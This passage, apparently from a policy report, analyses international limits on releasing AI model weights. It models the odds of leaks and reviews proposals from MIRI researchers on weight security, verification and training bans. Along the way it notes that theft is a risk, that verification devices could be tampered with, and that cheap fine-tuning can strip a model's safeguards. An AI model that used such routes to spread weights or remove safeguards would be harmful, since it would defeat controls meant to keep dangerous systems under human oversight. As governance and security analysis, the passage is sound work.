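The calculations so far treat q as a fixed property of a developer's security. But q also depends on how much people want the weights, and a successful limit makes them more desirable. People have little reason to risk prison by stealing a model when they can download a comparable one for free, but if every developer withholds such models, theft may be the only way for an outsider to get one without restrictions.

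*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda on protecting AI systems, says that a country could wipe out what may be years of a rival's technological advantage by stealing a leading model's weights.

If greater demand tripled q, each developer's yearly chance of a leak, from 2% to 6%, the chance of at least one leak in a year among ten sincere developers would rise from 18% to 46%. The size of the increase is invented, but its direction seems right. That is awkward for an agreement, because the more fully developers keep their promises, the harder other people will try to take the weights they withhold.

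A thief is also harder to influence than a holdout. The other parties can offer a holdout money or technology, or threaten it with sanctions, but they may not know who the thief is. A government could even sign a limit on release, keep it, and still steal other members' models, since spying on them would not break a promise about publication.

Better security might partly offset the effect if it came with an agreement. Governments that care enough to sign one might share intelligence about threats or make common security standards a condition of membership. That would lower q, though probably more slowly than the limit raised demand.

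### What proposed agreements would do about weights

Much of the detailed work on international limits comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation whose researchers favour halting the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. They mainly fear an AI that escapes human control, so they worry more about anyone building such a system than about who can download it. This partly explains why most of their proposals treat securing weights as a second line of defence.

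*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists six ways to keep powerful models and methods from spreading and rates how ready each one is. "High" means that no technical obstacle remains, "medium" means that real-world use would take significant effort, and "low" means that no working prototype exists. The last column relates each measure to the risk of a public release.

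| Measure | Readiness in 2025 | What it would change |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on open release | High | Lowers p |
| Controlled access for a limited set of users | High | Lets people use a model without holding a copy |
| Security for model weights | Medium | Lowers q |
| Security for algorithmic secrets | Medium | Makes it harder for a new developer to catch up |
| Models that run only on specific hardware | Low | Makes a leaked copy hard to use |
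| Models that resist harmful fine-tuning | Low | Makes dangerous abilities harder to unlock in a leaked copy |

The ratings are right about which step is harder. Governments could ban the publication of dangerous models immediately, without new technology, but keeping the weights private would take much more work. Barnett and colleagues concluded that most plans for a halt need both a ban and secure weights, because control may become impossible once a model has spread.

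In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggested using strong security to keep weights from leaving a data centre, and then monitoring that data centre closely. Inspectors would have far fewer places to watch than if copies were spread across many companies. They also thought the United States might not need an international agreement, at least for a while, if it combined strict controls on chip exports with very strong security for its weights, because it could then regulate the leading developers by itself.

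One of Scher and Thiergart's proposals for detecting secret training would also hinder the theft of weights. Training a model across many groups of chips requires the groups to exchange huge amounts of data, while answering users' questions in text requires very little. Inspectors could therefore allow fast connections within a group of, say, 128 chips but only very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections would also slow a thief copying the weights out. Scher and Thiergart listed weight security among the tasks that have to start early, and warned that most of the methods they described would take years of research.

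Verification can also put weights at risk. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways for countries to check on each other, including devices that intercept the data passing between chips, interviews with staff, and spying. It warns that careless verification could expose sensitive information, and calls for both sides to vet any interception device thoroughly. Somebody who tampered with one might be able to use it to steal the model.

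The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would forbid members to interfere with each other's "national technical means" of verification, a term from nuclear arms control that the draft defines to include cyber capabilities. It would also forbid deliberate concealment that impedes such verification. Members would have to use these means lawfully, but disputes could still arise. If a government locked foreign hackers out of its data centres, it could call this ordinary protection of its weights, while a suspicious rival could call it concealment.

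**Weights tied to particular machines.** A developer could design a model to run only on certain hardware, for example by encrypting the weights so that only approved chips can unlock them. A leak would still make the files public, but most people couldn't use them. If this defeated nine leaks in ten, the 18% risk in the first example would fall to about 2%. *AI Security Priorities* suggests that hardware that controls the use of weights could also let countries prove to each other that they are keeping their promises about who has access. Barnett and colleagues' low rating is a reason for caution about both ideas.

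Governments could also require chips to run only approved models. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, considered this as a way to stop people from using AI for banned research. It would also keep a leaked model off any chip that enforced the rule. Scher noted that the closest precedent is copy protection on films and music, which has a poor record.

The rule would also apply only to chips that inspectors knew about. Scher wrote that a cluster of eight H100s is small enough to be "effectively undetectable", and a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits per parameter would fit on seven. The draft treaty would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, partly because smaller ones are hard to find. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB of memory, so a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro would not fit at 4 bits per parameter, but at 3 bits it would take up 1,125 GB and narrowly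 fit.

Scher also doubted that companies' own security could stop a well-resourced state. Scher therefore treated preventing anyone from developing such models as the first line of defence, and keeping them from spreading as the second.

The draft treaty would prevent leaks of large models by banning their training. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ computing operations, a hundredth of the size at which California's SB 53 starts to apply. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Scher and colleagues argued that governments need to stop "before dangerous AI systems have been trained", because they would otherwise also have to control how people use the finished models, which is more intrusive.

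None of the treaty's fifteen articles is devoted to securing weights. There is less need for one because a model that nobody trains can't leak. If everyone obeyed the treaty, both p and q would be zero for new models above the threshold.

It could not do the same for models that already exist. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained above the threshold by mid-2025. They conceded that people would keep using the many whose weights were public, and proposed banning only modifications that take more than 10²³ operations. That ban would not stop anyone from removing a model's safeguards by fine-tuning. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, by a common rule of thumb, so fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on a million tokens takes about 4 × 10¹⁷. This is less than 1/20,000 of the level at which the treaty would require monitoring.

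The treaty would also create a new custodian of model weights, because its technical body could demand copies of any model trained under its supervision, including the finished one. The draft requires that body to maintain "robust security practices" but does not define them. If the threshold is low enough, these models would be too weak to do much harm if they became public. But a fixed threshold would allow stronger models as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third every year. After four years at that rate, a permitted run could produce a model that would have needed 81 times as much computing power at the start. To prevent this, the treaty would restrict research into better methods and let the technical body lower the threshold.

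A ban on training requires developers to give up much more than a limit on release does, because a developer that withholds its weights can still sell access to the model, as Anthropic does with Claude. Some parties that would accept a limit on release would therefore refuse a training ban or cheat on it. In the example of ten sincere developers, a training ban would remove the 18% risk of an involuntary release. But if it also made just one of them 20% likely to break away, build the model and publish it, the overall risk of release would be slightly higher than before.
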